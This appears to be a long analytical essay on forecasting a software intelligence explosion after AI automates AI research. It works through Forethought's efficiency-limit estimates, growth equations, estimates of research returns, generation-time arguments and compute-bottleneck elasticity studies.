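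Davidson and Houlden assume that training this first AI takes 10^28 FLOP. At 10^21 useful FLOP/s, the imagined data centre would need 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. A person's learning over thirty years takes about 10^24 FLOP. If the trained AI does as much useful work per operation as a human expert's brain, its training is 10^28 ÷ 10^24 = 10^4 times less efficient than the person's learning. Davidson and Houlden widen this estimate of 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6.

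Carlsmith's estimates for the brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so thirty years of learning could take anything from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Even if the figure of 10^28 FLOP for AI is exactly right, the gap between the two could be anywhere from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. The 10^28 figure adds further uncertainty, because it was a guess about a system that nobody had built at the time.

Forethought estimates how far AI could surpass the efficiency of human learning by listing seven ways a person's education falls short of the ideal and giving a range for each.

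| Shortcoming of human learning | Possible gain | In OOMs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 | A law measured on language models, applied to brains by analogy |
| Little of the data is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Rough count of study hours |
| Teaching material is far from ideal | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 | Guess |
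| Brains must obey physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 | Known constraints, guessed effect |
| Most people are well below the best possible human | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Known variation, guessed effect |
| Evolution did not find the best learning rule | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 | Guess |
| People must coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 | Guess |
| All seven multiplied | 7,000 to 9 × 10^13 times | 4 to 14 | |

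The first row uses a rule named after Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The rule says that a developer with a fixed amount of compute gets the best result by training a network on about 20 tokens per weight. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, which play the role of weights, and Davidson and Houlden count one piece of data per second, or 10^9 in thirty years. Under this rule, the brain should get 2 × 10^15 pieces, which would take more than 60 million years at one per second. Tamay Besiroglu, who has studied these scaling laws, calculated for them that a network with a better balance of size and data would match the brain's result with 4.5 OOMs less compute.

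The second row is mostly simple arithmetic. A person training to become an AI researcher studies relevant material for at most eight of every 24 hours, which gives a factor of 3, and hours spent on poetry or history raise it. For the third row, Davidson and Houlden reason that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and that AI could prepare even better material, including demonstrations of work that no human can do.

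The next three rows concern the brain. The first is about constraints that computers escape. The brain's signals travel slowly between distant parts, it can't use one set of weights in several places as a Transformer does, and each synapse adjusts itself using only what happens nearby. Computers have other constraints, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory. The row on human variation is about combining all the mutations that make some people more intelligent than others, which might add more than 100 IQ points. The row on the learning rule is about inefficiencies that evolution may well have left in the brain because it searches blindly. For example, it left giraffes with a nerve that runs down the neck and back up to end near where it began. The last row is about groups, since copies of an AI could pass their internal states to one another directly, without putting them into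 words.

Only the first two rows are based on anything like a measurement, and the measurement for the first comes from a different kind of learner. For the other five, the direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is a guess. The step up to human efficiency is better supported than the steps beyond it, because human brains already learn that efficiently, while no existing system shows that the further steps are possible.

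Davidson and Houlden thought 14 OOMs was extremely high and suspected that some rows count the same gain twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding 2 to 6 OOMs for reaching human efficiency gives their final range of 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11.

An earlier research note from the same organisation, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gave a higher figure. It took GPT-6, then still hypothetical, as the starting point and assumed that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That put GPT-6 at 10^29 FLOP, or 5 OOMs above a human life. The note added 4 to 12 OOMs for gains beyond human learning, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The later midpoint is two OOMs lower. One OOM comes from a change in the assumed training run, and the other from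 cutting the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 12 to 10. Neither change came from a new measurement, so a difference of two OOMs between such estimates means little.

### What the estimate may have got wrong

Davidson and Houlden were right to worry about double counting. An AI with a better learning rule would need less data, so it would gain less from a cure for the brain's shortage of data. Experiments on real networks show how large this overlap can be. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate components, they got 21.7, but the components together gave only 7.9. Patel and Han's factors of 12 for data and 3.7 for recipes multiply to 44, but the combined gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. In both cases, the combined gain in orders of magnitude was around 70% of the sum of the separate gains.

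Seventy per cent of 14 is 9.8, almost exactly Davidson and Houlden's new upper end. The agreement is partly luck, since experiments on tiny networks are weak evidence about the limits of all possible software. But the same correction should also apply to the lower end, which they left at 4. That would reduce it to 2.8, and the total range would start at about 5 OOMs instead of 6.

Applying the Chinchilla rule to brains is more doubtful. Davidson and Houlden concede that the ideal balance for a brain may be completely different, but argue that brains very plausibly still get too little data, because no animal lives long enough to learn for thousands of years. That argument supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Taken literally, Besiroglu's figure means that 3 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to learn what a person learns in thirty years. This is only three times the largest budget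 in Patel and Han's experiment, which produced models far less capable than an educated adult.

Counting only one piece of data per second is probably part of the problem, since a second of seeing and hearing contains much more information than a token of text. If each second counted as a thousand pieces, the ideal education would take 60,000 years instead of 60 million. The other six rows together give 3 to 9 OOMs before any correction for double counting.

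Evolution shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, and in a sense this was training too. Counting only what happens after birth could make human learning look more efficient than it is, which would shrink the first gap of 2 to 6 OOMs. However, Forethought estimates that the human genome can hold no more than about 10^9 bits of instructions for learning, against 10^14 synapses, or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. Evolution therefore can't have stored much detailed knowledge in the connections. It must have passed on mostly a compact recipe for growing a brain that learns well, and once someone has found such a recipe, every later training run can use it without repeating the search.

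Finding such efficient software might still take a lot of compute. Evolution tested its recipes on an enormous number of animals, and an AI developer would need a more efficient way to search. The estimate is for the best possible software, which a developer might never find.

The true value could also lie outside the range of 6 to 16 OOMs. Forethought's model treats all values inside the range as equally likely and all others as impossible, although Davidson and Houlden call this one of their most uncertain assumptions. They note that most of the range is far beyond anything in the historical record. Their example of a large past gain is a fall of 2 OOMs in three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2. Ho's 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 is about 4.3 OOMs, and even that depended on larger and larger training runs. But Davidson and Houlden also think that freedom from the brain's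 physical constraints, or a fundamentally better learning rule, could produce gains larger than their upper figures. A new kind of AI might also make progress that effective compute measures badly.

The lower half of the range seems better supported. Reaching it would require human-level efficiency, which humans show is possible, plus further gains that are larger than any achieved so far, but not absurdly larger. Reaching 16 would require almost every factor to be near its maximum.

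### More from the same compute, or the same from less

A gain in efficiency can let a developer train a better model with the same compute or an equally good model with less. If software became ten times as efficient at every scale, the gain would be one order of magnitude (OOM) whichever way the developer used it. But real gains may vary with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, is large only in big training runs.

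Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 OOMs is for getting better models from the same compute. Applying it to getting the same capability from less compute leads to absurd results. Eleven OOMs below 10^28 FLOP is 10^17 FLOP, the smallest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, and it is surely impossible to train a top AI researcher with that. As Davidson and Houlden say, no software could make a basic calculator match a human expert. A forecast that human-level AI will run on trivial hardware after an intelligence explosion is probably based on this mistake.

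On the intended reading, a gain of eleven OOMs from 10^28 FLOP would make the final model as capable as one trained by the original methods with 10^39 FLOP. The imagined data centre would need 10^18 seconds for that run, more than twice the age of the universe. Since nobody could ever make the comparison, effective compute at this scale could only be extrapolated. Besiroglu's 4.5 OOMs, which support the largest row of the table, are also an estimate of how much less compute would give the same result. Counting them as a gain in ability assumes that the saving stays as large for a far more capable system.

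Training efficiency also affects how many workers the developer can run. Using the Chinchilla rule, Forethought estimates that when training becomes four times as efficient, a model of the same ability needs only a half to a quarter as much compute to run. The first 4 OOMs would therefore allow 100 to 10,000 times as many workers at the original level of ability. Starting from 20 million, the developer could run 2 billion to 200 billion workers if it wanted more researchers instead of better ones.

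Forethought's range is a reasonable choice for the developer's table, as long as its midpoint isn't presented as a measurement. Faster code and lower-precision numbers add another 0.7 orders of magnitude, but that is small compared with the uncertainty in the range.

| The developer's software at its limit | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Room for improvement after full automation of AI research | 11 OOMs | 6 to 16 OOMs |
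| Effective compute on the same chips, relative to software at full automation | 10^32 FLOP/s | 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP/s |

The estimate covers only efficiency gains made after AI can do all of the research. That may be years away, and progress before then reduces the gains that remain. If better software lets a developer reach that point with a training run of 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^28, the gap to human learning is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 4, and the central estimate of the remaining gains falls from 11 orders of magnitude to 9.

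## Calculating how fast and how far the loop runs on fixed hardware

Room for eleven orders of magnitude of software improvement would matter little if using it took a century. The speed of improvement depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce that looks for the next one, but the easiest improvements tend to come first, so the next one takes more work. Economists have a model of research that combines these effects using only a few parameters.

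### The growth equation

In their paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden apply this model to a developer whose AI does all of the research while its stock of chips stays the same. With some constants merged, it has three equations:

- dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β)
- R = L^α C^(1−α)
- L = hS

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the rate at which it improves. R is the research input, which combines L, the amount of thinking, with C, the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work among researchers working at the same time. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research input makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The larger β is, the more quickly improvements become harder to find. The constants a and h set the starting pace.

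The third equation closes the loop by making the amount of thinking proportional to S. This follows from the model's unusual measure of software, which doubles when the developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves enough to help research as much as doubling the copies would.

Substituting the second and third equations into the first and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software, a constant times S^(λα−β). Each time S doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(λα−β). The doubling time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before.

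Davidson and Houlden rewrite the exponent with two quantities that are easier to estimate. The first is p = λα. If the developer suddenly had twice as many researchers, progress would be 2^p times as fast. The second is the returns to research, r = λα/β, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since β = p/r, the exponent β − λα equals p/r − p, and the rule becomes:

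next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the one before, whereas each takes longer if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give p = 0.3 and r = 1.2.

### Two cases worked by hand

The calculation also needs an initial doubling time. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, in their units, has recently doubled every 3 months. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months and shorten it to 6 months to allow for post-training. They then halve that to 3 months because they think doubling training efficiency improves AI more than doubling the number of copies would.

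Davidson and Houlden then assume that full automation at first makes software progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The imagined AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much thinking, but under the growth equation it makes progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers contributes a factor of 30^0.3 = 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes more, 30^0.5 = 5.5, because it causes no duplication. Surveys of AI researchers imply overall factors between 10 and 28. They chose the lower figure of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time of full automation.

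The result is similar for the one-gigawatt developer. Its 20 million AI workers would be 10,000 times as many as a human research staff of 2,000, so the initial speed-up would be 10,000^0.3, or about 16. With only 200,000 workers, it would be about 4. A 100-fold error in the size of the workforce therefore changes the initial speed-up by only a factor of 4.

Suppose first that r is 2. The exponent is 0.3 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.15, so each doubling takes 2^−0.15 = 0.901 times as long as the last. The first three take 0.375, 0.338 and 0.305 months, and the first ten take 2.5 months in total. Even an endless series of doublings would take only 0.375 ÷ (1 − 0.901) = 3.8 months. In this version of the model, only a limit on software can stop the growth.

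If r is 0.6, the exponent is 0.3 × (1.67 − 1) = 0.2, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Ten doublings still take only 7.6 months, compared with 30 months at the pace before AI took over the research. After 15 doublings, which take about 18 months, software is back to that earlier pace of one doubling every 3 months.

The second case shows why full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. Forecasters often estimate when AI will be able to do all of the research and mistakenly treat that date as the start of runaway growth. A forecast that gives such a date but no value for r probably contains this error. Progress can still speed up dramatically when r is below 1. With r at 0.6, the developer gets about two and a half times as many doublings in those 18 months as it would have had at the old pace.

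### Adding the limit

Davidson and Houlden represent the limit on software by making r fall by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They treat one OOM of effective compute as a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to extra compute. Software alone would therefore need two years for one OOM, which is 8 doublings at one every 3 months. The central estimate of 11 OOMs comes to 88 doublings.

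These doublings count equivalent copies, so they don't convert to effective compute at the usual 0.3 OOMs each. Multiplying the 88 doublings by 0.3 would give 26 OOMs, more than twice the intended figure.

If r starts at 1.2 and falls to zero over 88 doublings, it drops by about 0.014 each time and passes below 1 after 15 doublings. Applying the rule step by step with the other central values gives the following course:

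| Time since full automation | Doublings so far | Gain in effective compute | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 days |
| 3.3 months | 10 | 1.3 OOMs | 9 days |
| 6.2 months | 20 | 2.5 OOMs | 9 days |
| 12 months | 35 | 4.4 OOMs | 17 days |
| 24 months | 47 | 5.9 OOMs | 2 months |
| 29 months | 49 | 6.1 OOMs | 3 months |

Most of the gain comes in the first year. After 29 months, software progress has slowed to its old pace with almost 5 of the 11 OOMs unused, and it keeps slowing. On these inputs, the developer would gain about 6 OOMs in practice, so the distance to the limit is a poor guide to the actual gain. This result assumes that r falls in a straight line, which Davidson and Houlden warn could be badly wrong. The developer would use nearly all of the 11 OOMs if r stayed near its starting value until software was close to the limit, but could gain much less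 than 6 if r fell early.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most in the first year.

| Input changed | Low value | Progress in the first year | High value | Progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up (central value 8) | 2 | 1.1 years' worth | 32 | 6.7 years' worth |
| Starting r (1.2) | 0.6 | 1.5 years' worth | 2.4 | 10 years' worth |
| Distance to the limit (11 OOMs) | 6 OOMs | 3.4 years' worth | 16 OOMs | 5.2 years' worth |
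| p (0.3) | 0.15 | 4.2 years' worth | 0.6 | 4.4 years' worth |

With every input at its central value, the first year brings 4.4 years' worth of AI progress. The initial speed-up and r can each change that figure by a factor of several. The distance to the limit was the hardest quantity to estimate, but it makes little difference in the first year unless r is high.

Davidson and Houlden drew each input at random from its range many times, rather than relying only on central values, and counted how often the explosion reached a given size. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%. The simulations assume that compute never grows, which makes the results too low, and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe,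 which makes them too high.

Davidson and Houlden's percentages are less stable than they suggest. In one variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of more than three years of progress within one year hardly changes, but the chance of more than ten nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. They say their main conclusion still holds.

| The developer's software loop | Central value | Range when one input changes |
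|---|---|---|
| Gain in the first year after full automation | 4 OOMs | 1 to 10 OOMs |
| Effective compute after that year, relative to software at full automation | 10^25 FLOP/s | 10^22 to 10^31 FLOP/s |
| Gain by the time software progress is back to its old pace | 6 OOMs, after about 29 months | 2 to 10 OOMs as r varies |

### Where the estimate of r comes from

Researchers measure r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) applies this method to several kinds of AI and concludes that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put r above 1. The speed of improvement varies widely between fields. The compute needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance halved about every 16 months for image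 recognition, every 4 to 6 months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the last two figures come from rougher studies of shorter periods.

Davidson and Houlden start from what they consider the best data, Epoch AI's study of image recognition. It found that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments.

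| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | Measured on image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also yields more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The measurement leaves out post-training | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger computers, on which new kinds of improvement become possible | 1.7 |
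| Subtract 0.5 | Improvements made before full automation use up some of the easy gains | 1.2 |

The fourth adjustment comes from comparing two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which looked only at the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden based the other adjustments mostly on judgement. For the first, they chose a factor of 2 because small experiments suggested about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5.

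The final value of r is far too close to 1 for adjustments this large to establish whether it is above or below 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a wide range, 0.4 to 3.6, spread uniformly on a log scale. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say progress will "probably" accelerate. Without the last adjustment, the range would be 0.57 to 5.1 and the probability would be 74%. The probability of acceleration therefore depends as much on their choices about r as on data.

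In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r separately for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, so only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. If they defined an area too narrowly, they missed people outside it whose work contributed to it.

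Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. They average the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, ignore any shortage of compute, and start with software doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

That result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, the opposite of what happens when they duplicate each other's work. Dividing 1.40 by 1.01 gives an r of about 1.39. If r stays at 1.39 but p is 0.3, as in Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. A tenfold acceleration from the same starting point then takes 40 doublings and about six years. Two forecasters can therefore agree that r is above 1 and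 still differ by years over when anyone would notice, so an estimate of the acceleration needs to give p as well as r.

These values of r all come from a period when AI developers were rapidly adding computers, and some gains, such as those from the Transformer, depended on the added computers. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the estimates to be too high for a developer with fixed hardware, though most estimates leave out post-training, which could make them too low. They also point out that economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, so nobody knows whether they hold when growth is many times faster.

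### What happens when each cycle takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as though every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In the example with r at 2.4, software doubles every five hours at its fastest. No developer could train and test a new model that often with current methods.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this gap between equation and reality changes the kind of growth to expect. He distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. A loop that doubles ability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds, but half the generation time. The two loops look identical in a continuous equation.

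If every generation takes at least a month, the developer can complete only a finite number of them in any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so ability can't go to infinity in that period, however large the gains are. Ord proves that ability could go to infinity in a finite period only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into it. If they do shrink that fast, even small gains per generation are enough. For r = 2, the equation gives an endless series of doublings in 3.8 months, which would need generation times to shrink in this way.

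Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If each generation squares the ability of the one before, ability goes from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. The doubling time keeps shrinking even though each generation takes as long as the last. Ord thinks this growth is the normal result of a strong feedback loop, while economists' equations go straight from exponential growth to growth that reaches infinity.

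Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can take seconds to rewrite the program around a model, such as the one that gives it tools, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains probably run out soon. Better pretraining takes months. He therefore expects growth during an explosion to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the generation time stops falling, and level off as software nears its limit.

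His argument affects the large explosions most. In the example with r at 2.4, software doubles 81 times in the first year. If each generation took three months, moving to each new model would have to be equivalent to running about a million times as many copies of the one before. The central case needs 35 doublings, or about nine per generation, so each new model would be equivalent to about 500 times as many copies, which is still a very large jump. However, when Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the developer spends part of its gains on faster training, the results hardly changed.

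Ord also concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because what happens depends on how the returns and the generation time change later. If an index of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it need not be heading towards infinity. He thinks the process could be dangerous even without an explosion. If AI made all research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

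### How strong the loop is now

The estimates so far describe a future in which AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop, with people still in it, is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or more compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort
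- the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of points that AI gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7

For the first, they assume efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the ratio is 1. For the third, they use 6.5 points, which is equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase in compute. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15, so each point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

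Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with the gain in engineers' productivity over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the earlier model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of about ninefold.

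The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling of productivity over 16 points would be a gain of only 4% per point. Even these figures overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute, which faster engineers do not supply.

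The threshold is also uncertain. If software efficiency has been rising tenfold each year, as in Ho's newer estimate, rather than threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which would put the 9% above it. So the conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends on which estimate of software progress is right. That conclusion would be safer if the true productivity gain is well below fourfold, as seems likely.

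In a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the gain per point is probably still rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find AI much more valuable than before. But it also means that research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would lower the return to research.

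### The sceptics' case

The oldest objection is that research gets harder as it advances. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main arguments in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The history of technology supports him. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed more and more research effort.

Davidson and Houlden's model already includes this objection as the parameter β. The growing difficulty of finding improvements prevents acceleration only if it outpaces the growth of the workforce, which was slow in the past. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They calculate that after full automation, better software could increase an AI workforce a hundredfold in months or years, even at today's pace of improvement.

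Thorstad's objection has more force against the assumption that r will stay high. Returns diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in AI software, and Davidson and Houlden accept that AI software may come to resemble those fields. In a broad survey of algorithms that Eth and Davidson cite, mostly covering algorithms outside AI, nearly half of the algorithm families had hardly improved in several decades on problems with very large amounts of data. Some of them may have been close to the best possible from early on. If important parts of AI training are like that, r could fall well before software reaches any limit that comparisons with the brain suggest.

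Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of progress, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. One OOM is 8 doublings, so for Erdil and Barnett to be right, the pace of progress would have to return to its old level by then. If full automation makes progress 8 times as fast, this happens, by the growth equation, when r is about 0.44, close to the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. If the initial speed-up is a factor of 2, r need only be as low as about 0.7, a much less extreme value. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a sudden abundance of researchers would help when they all have to share the same computers for experiments.

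The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement", and METR's note lists him among those who reserve the term recursive self-improvement for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers describe a loop with losses, in which each round adds less than the one before. If software efficiency rises by 1%, AI gains 0.065 points on the index. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so effort rises by about 0.6%, which eventually adds another 0.6% to efficiency. The next round adds 0.36%, and the one after that about 0.2%. Including the initial 1%, the whole series adds up to 2.5%.

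This is like a reactor with k at about 0.6. The loop multiplies the effect of every outside push, such as hiring more researchers or buying more chips, by about two and a half, but it does not sustain itself. AI could therefore speed up progress considerably while Lambert's description remained accurate. The amplification grows quickly as the losses shrink. At 12% per point instead of 9%, the first return would be about 0.8% and the series would add up to nearly 5%. At the 15% threshold, the series would have no finite sum.

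## Testing whether a shortage of compute or data stops the loop early

The developer's software gains so far depend on an assumption in the growth equation that more thinking always speeds up research, even if the compute for experiments never grows. Sceptics doubt this. They argue that nobody can tell by thought alone whether a new training method works, and testing it takes compute. A million extra researchers could plan the tests better and waste fewer of them, but after that the number of tests the compute allowed would limit progress. Ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery would need more tests than the last, and progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

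At 10^21 useful FLOP/s, the imagined data centre could devote half of its compute to experiments and have about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP a year for them. Forethought assumes that a full training run takes 10^28 FLOP. If a useful experiment needs 1% of a full run, the developer's 20 million AI workers would have to share about 160 experiments a year, but they would have 1.6 million if a millionth of a full run is enough.

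### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The standard formula treats σ as constant:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the research input, K is experimental compute, L is the amount of thinking, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ), the version used in the growth equation.

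Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 1,000. If thinking replaces experiments perfectly, F is the average of the two inputs, (1 + 1,000) ÷ 2, or about 500. If σ is 1, F is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If the inputs are strict complements, F equals the smaller of them and stays at 1. For any σ below 1, F has an upper limit, however much L rises.

| Elasticity σ | Research input after a thousandfold increase in thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
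|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 500 times | none |
| 2.58 | 330 times | none |
| 1 | 32 times | none |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0 (strict complements) | no change | no change |

An elasticity of 1 means only that there is no ceiling, though it is often misread as meaning that compute is no obstacle. Forecasts based on this misreading usually multiply the pace of research by the number of AI researchers.

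The weight γ matters too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates it from spending, since in a competitive market an input's share of the budget should match its weight. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59 to 75% of AI companies' research spending, and use two thirds. At an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in thinking would then raise the research input only tenfold. This weighting would also divide their estimates of r by three, from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, so progress would not accelerate by itself even without a ceiling.

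Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for runaway growth with fixed compute depend on σ. In the notation of the growth equation, for growth to run away, λ must exceed β if σ is above 1, and (1−γ)λ must exceed β if σ is exactly 1. Davidson and Houlden's values meet the first condition easily (0.6 against 0.25) and the second narrowly (0.3 against 0.25). If σ is below 1, growth runs away only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. A fixed human staff could then set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

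### What four laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. A developer that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. According to the formula, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute raises compute per employee by σ%, so the slope of a line through the data is an estimate of σ. With 27 observations, each covering one developer in one year, the slope was 2.58, which implies easy substitution.

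The second version assumes that experiments are useful only if they grow along with the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used in a frontier training run. These experiments have become more expensive. If the price of computation halves while training runs grow tenfold, an experiment at 1% of frontier scale costs five times as much as before. Developers kept paying for larger experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

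| Data used | σ if raw compute is the input | σ if near-frontier experiments are the input |
|---|---|---|
| All four developers | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors from simulations. Two standard errors either side of the main estimate in the first column gives a rough 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.9. The same interval for the estimate next to it has an upper end of about 0.7. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the first-column estimate in the last row is 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold from the main estimate.

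The data are weaker than these intervals suggest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report on research compute, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every developer in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Using the ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the equation's very close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the staff counts include people who do no research.

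Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the slope, and it changed the slope completely. The findings are inconclusive, as Cunningham and colleagues say, but they narrow the dispute to whether useful experiments must grow with frontier models. Compute is a severe bottleneck if they must, and may not be one otherwise.

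### Davidson's reply, and how it holds up

Davidson had already answered the objection in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, April 2025). He was replying to Epoch AI, which took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before it gained one order of magnitude. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If these estimates applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make it only 2 to 100 times as fast.

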